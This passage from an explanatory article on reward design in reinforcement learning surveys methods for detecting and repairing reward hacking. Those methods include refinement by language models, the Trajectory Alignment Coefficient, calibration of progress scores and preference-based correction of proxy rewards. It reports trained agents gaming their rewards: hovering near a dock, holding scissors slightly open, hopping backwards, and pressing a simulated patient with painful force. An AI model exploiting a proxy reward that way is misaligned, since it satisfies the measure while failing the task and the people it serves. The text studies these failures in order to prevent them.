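To correct such faults, the researchers trained an agent on each reward for 500 episodes. They then sent the reward's code, the results and any warnings back to the language model, which wrote a new version. After up to three revisions, they trained a fresh agent for 3,000 episodes. The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

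| Task | No shaping | First version | After refinement | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor (search a corridor for a key) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap (cross a room without touching lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms (find a goal in one of four rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Refinement made a large difference on the first two tasks. On the other two, every kind of shaping did worse than no shaping, and refinement recovered only part of the loss. A designer who compared only the two machine-written versions for LavaGap would see an improvement of 16 percentage points and miss that the agent did better without either.

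### How much the warnings contribute

Refinement also gives the agent extra training and the language model extra tries. Extra training alone explains little, since an agent without shaping reached only 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 after training for as many episodes as the whole refinement process. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the feedback to find out what it contributed.

| Feedback to the language model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
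|---|---|---|
| Results, a general list of common faults, and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Results and the general list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

Much of the benefit came from the general list, which requires no diagnosis. The differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Writing three rewards independently and keeping the best also worked well, with 92.3% success on DoorKey-8×8.

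In a stricter comparison, the researchers gave each of three language models the general list and a full description of the environment before it wrote its first version. Across both tasks, none of the six differences between the first and refined versions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek V4 Pro's first versions already achieved 99.5% on DoorKey-8×8, which left almost no room for improvement. On KeyCorridor, Claude Opus 5's average rose from 84.2% to 99.9%, while Haiku's fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. The case for logging completion separately is therefore stronger than the case for using it to refine the first version in this way.

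The method assumes that a program can check whether each training attempt succeeded. It doesn't need a complete statement of the true objective, but this also means it won't flag a controller that finishes the task recklessly.

### False alarms

The thresholds depend on the scale of the reward. A docking vehicle passes 0.5 after two safe steps, so the first rule would flag almost any early policy. Wang and colleagues found that changing the thresholds affected tasks differently, and they do not recommend their values as universal limits.

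The rule failed completely on two simulated running and hopping tasks. These tasks have no finish line, so the program recorded a success rate of zero in every round, while the average return was about 2,000. The program issued a reward-hacking warning each time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

The researchers replaced the rule for these tasks with one that compares returns in the first and second halves of the trial run. The new rule stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the robots' performance. Longer training was more effective for the hopping robot. Its return was 882 after 1,600 episodes with the standard reward, compared with 525 for the original refinement method over the same total number of episodes.

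False alarms may also occur on tasks with a clear goal. In three-run tests on KeyCorridor, success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers switched off the warning about reward hacking. But three runs are weak evidence. Success fell to 18% when the researchers switched off a third warning, for stalled learning, which should have had no effect because that warning could not appear in trial runs of 500 episodes.

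### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

Designers can also look for a mismatch before training, by asking people to rank some attempts and checking whether the reward ranks them the same way. Knox and colleagues' comparison of a crash with a parked car is a test of this kind with two attempts. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for larger sets, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

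coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs of attempts that the reward and the people rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the people's ranking. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The table applies the formula to four docking attempts, listed from best to worst as the designers would rank them. The last column replaces the step reward and bonus with only a penalty of 1 per step.

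| Attempt | Return with B = 60 | Return with B = 120 | Return with −1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock at step 20 | 70 | 130 | −20 |
| Dock at step 200 | 160 | 220 | −200 |
| Hover until step 200 | 100 | 100 | −200 |
| Crash after 4 steps | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| **Coefficient** | **0.33** | **0.67** | **−0.18** |

With a bonus of 60, the reward ranks prompt docking below both late docking and hovering. This reverses two of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Raising the bonus to 120 corrects one of those pairs. With only the step penalty, the crash ranks above everything else and two attempts tie, so the coefficient is (2 − 3)/√(6 × 5), or −0.18.

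People can also rank gambles, which shows how much risk a reward allows. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes one time in ten then has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, though most people would prefer the parked car. Their ranking matches the reward's on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is again 0.67.

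A high coefficient does not guarantee good behaviour after training, because it gives every pair the same weight. Suppose the vehicle hovers in one of twelve attempts. The reward ranks that attempt first and the people rank it last, but the two rankings agree on the other eleven. Only 11 of the 66 pairs are reversed, so the coefficient is still 0.67, although training would favour the attempt that the people like least. Without the hovering attempt in the sample, the coefficient would be 1. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting very different kinds of attempts, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards.

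They also prove that potential-based shaping never changes the coefficient in tasks without an end, as long as the attempts in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. A designer can then add such shaping without collecting new rankings.

### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners in a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can eat only at a food source and only when it isn't thirsty. In each round, participants saw two reward functions and a ranking of 12 attempts, and chose the reward function they thought fit the ranking better. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. Adding a chart of the rankings raised this to 95%.

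The coefficient requires trustworthy rankings but not a true reward function. In this study, the researchers produced the ranking from the task's own performance measure, so it had none of the errors a human expert might make.

In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 other practitioners set the eight weights in a reward for a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft. The human judgments came from one of the researchers, who had watched pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each. All participants could see the returns that their weights gave to 15 of these pairs, and six also saw the coefficient.

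Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five participants' rewards. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small and their results varied widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The coefficient saved little work, as participants changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

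The researchers therefore developed a version that a computer can maximize directly. For each pair, it subtracts the return of the other attempt from that of the preferred one, multiplies the result by a constant and applies the tanh function, which keeps the value between −1 and 1. Each pair can then add at most 2 to the training loss, however badly the reward misranks the two attempts. With the usual loss for learning from preferences, a single mistaken label can have a much larger effect, because the loss keeps growing as the label and the reward disagree more. In three simulated control tasks, rewards learned with the new loss worked at least as well as those learned with the usual one.

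### Checking progress against final success

Some rewards include an estimate of how much of the task is done. A designer can test that estimate the way one would test a weather forecast. About 70% of the attempts that end with a progress score near 0.7 should have succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on their web-browsing agents. They broke each task into conditions that a program can check in the website's database, such as whether an order exists and has the right contents. The progress score is the weighted share of conditions that hold. At each step the agent earns half the change in this score, so it loses the reward for any progress it undoes. It also earns 1 for completing the task and receives small penalties for time and for invalid updates.

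The researchers compared this database score with two others on attempts by partly trained agents. One counted visible activity, such as clicks and form entries. The other was a language model's estimate of progress, based on the pages shown to the agent. Only the database score was close to the actual success rates. The activity score was high for many failed attempts, and the language model overestimated progress when a page looked right but the database behind it was wrong.

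They also measured the *high-progress failure rate*, the share of failures among attempts with a progress score above 0.8. This rate helps designers detect hovering. If progress in the docking task is the share of the distance covered, a vehicle that starts 20 metres away and hovers one metre from the port scores 0.95. If 70 of 100 attempts with scores above 0.8 never docked, the score rewards getting close but is a poor predictor of docking.

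A score can rank attempts correctly and still fail this test. If every success scores 0.95 and every failure 0.90, the ranking is perfect, but the score greatly overstates how likely the failed attempts were to succeed. The result also depends on which policy made the attempts, so designers need to repeat the test as training continues. Each repetition requires an exact way to check whether the task was completed, which Zhang and colleagues had because their program could read the database.

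### How often machine-written rewards fail

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted failures in the rewards that two automatic systems, Eureka and URDP, produced for 20 tasks with a pair of simulated robot hands. Eureka has a language model write several reward functions, trains a policy on each, and has the model improve the best one. URDP also searches for good weights for the reward terms.

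| System | High reward but the task fails | Reward and success both stay near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 10.4% | 21.2% |
| URDP | 4.7% | 12.6% |

In one task, the hands had to open a pair of scissors, and the reward included a term for how far open the scissors were. The policy held them slightly open and collected reward at every step without finishing the task. In another, a reward for how fast a pot rose made the training signal so erratic that the policy learned nothing.

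These percentages describe all the rewards the systems generated. Eureka discards most of its failures because it ranks rewards by how often the trained policy succeeds. Someone who used a language model's first suggestion without measuring success would lack this protection.

### Trial and error

People usually design rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward designed this way may be overfitted to the learning algorithm the designer used. Müller and Kudenko's grid shows how this can happen, since the same shaping reward led to success or failure depending on the learner's initial Q-values.

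To guard against this, Muslimani and colleagues judged each Hungry-Thirsty reward by training agents with three algorithms, several settings and ten random seeds. A designer can run a similar check to find out whether a reward is good in itself or only suits one set-up.

Booth and colleagues found that practitioners struggled to design rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, even though it has only four combinations of hunger and thirst to score. Some scored each state by how good it looked at that moment. Suppose the reward per step is 1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.9 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it is thirsty. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step, so if it stays beside the water and drinks when necessary, it averages about 0.82 per step. If the food is three steps away, going back and forth to eat averages only about 0.71. The best policy is therefore to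 stay by the water and never eat, even though each score seems sensible on its own.

Automatic systems can repeat the cycle of trial and error much faster. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) rebuilt six such systems in a common framework and compared them with equal amounts of training. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, eight rewards led to success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. The researchers also tested 30 separate design choices and found that only four clearly helped:

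- saving the policy from the point in training when it earned the most reward
- summarizing the feedback to the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the language model see the previous four rounds

More rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because later versions mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms.

### When the measure of success is also a proxy

All these systems need a measure of how well a policy performed. Most used the benchmark's own score, and one used a model that interprets images to evaluate video frames. To check what the benchmark scores meant, two of the researchers watched trained policies and rated how well each had completed its task.

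The raters' scores agreed well with the benchmark on tabletop tasks for a robot arm, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was only 0.36 on patient-care tasks and 0.26 on humanoid robot tasks. Some of the disagreement may come from the raters, because qualities such as contact force are hard to judge from video.

But the benchmark scores also had faults. On the humanoid's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs that earned a similar score by hopping backwards or rocking in place, which confirms that the score was at fault. In another task, a robot that scored well for scratching a simulated patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A separate score for the patient's preferences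 was low, so designers who logged it would have had a warning.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Once designers find a mismatch, they can keep the existing reward and learn a correction. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the corrected reward is

r = r_proxy + g

where a neural network learns the correction g from people's preferences. The method starts with a policy trained on the proxy and a *reference policy*, such as an older controller, which need not be very good. People compare an attempt by one with an attempt by the other. The program adjusts g, trains a new policy on the corrected reward and asks for more comparisons.

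Suppose that in the docking task with a bonus of 60, the trained vehicle hovers and earns 100, while an older controller docks slowly at step 60 and earns 90. People prefer the docking. Under the standard model of preferences, these rewards give this choice a probability of 1/(1 + e^(100 − 90)), or about 1 in 22,000, so the comparison shows a large error in the proxy.

The program could correct the ranking by raising the reward for docking or lowering the reward for hovering. The method favours lowering rewards, on the grounds that reward hacking usually exploits rewards that are too high. Here, taking about 0.06 from each of the last 180 steps of hovering would reverse the order. To favour reductions, the method adds two penalties to the usual preference loss. One discourages changing the rewards of either attempt in pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. The other discourages changing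 the rewards of the preferred attempt in pairs that it ranks wrongly. Both penalties shrink over successive rounds, so the method can still raise rewards that are too low.

The researchers tested the method on reward-hacking benchmarks, including the traffic and pandemic simulators. The method matched or outperformed those that learn a reward from preferences alone or correct the proxy in other ways, and it needed far fewer comparisons to train good policies.

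The method doesn't use the true reward directly, but it assumes that people's preferences reflect it. In the experiments, a program generated the preferences from a mathematical model, so the results don't show how well the method works when people overlook something, such as excessive force in a video. The method also depends on which attempts people see. They can rate docking above hovering only if one of the policies docks.

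### Writing a reward without feedback on the task

Yang and colleagues try to prevent the mismatch by learning from earlier tasks which reward terms lead to success. They took about 140 reward functions for 14 robot-hand tasks, trained policies with 30 different weightings of each, and recorded how well every policy performed. From these 4,200 training runs, their program built a graph of which terms affect success. For a new task, a language model receives the graph and leaves out any term that has no causal path to success.

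The language model wrote 16 candidate rewards for each of six new tasks, without revising them after seeing results. The average success rate was 0.85, comparable to that of systems that revise their rewards over several rounds. When the language model guessed the graph from the task description instead of using data from earlier tasks, the average fell to 0.09.

The researchers also tested whether the rewards could distinguish success from failure on a physical robot. People operated the robot by remote control and produced 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks. The researchers paired every success with every failure, which gave 625 pairs per task, and checked whether the success had the higher average reward per step. It did in 96.5% of pairs with the new method and 53.9% with rewards that a language model wrote without the graph, compared with the 50% expected from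 guessing.

Averaging reward over steps can hide the kind of error that causes hovering. With a bonus of 60, docking at step 20 averages 3.5 per step and hovering averages 0.5, so the docking reward would pass this test even though hovering has the higher return. A designer should therefore also compare total returns, using the discount factor from training.

This approach needs no measure of success on the new task while the language model writes the reward, but it needed one for every earlier training run. Collecting the data from those runs took about 50 hours on eight graphics processors. The graph also covers only the physical quantities in those earlier tasks. If a new task depended on others, such as liquid flow or the bending of a soft object, the designers would have to add them and collect more data.
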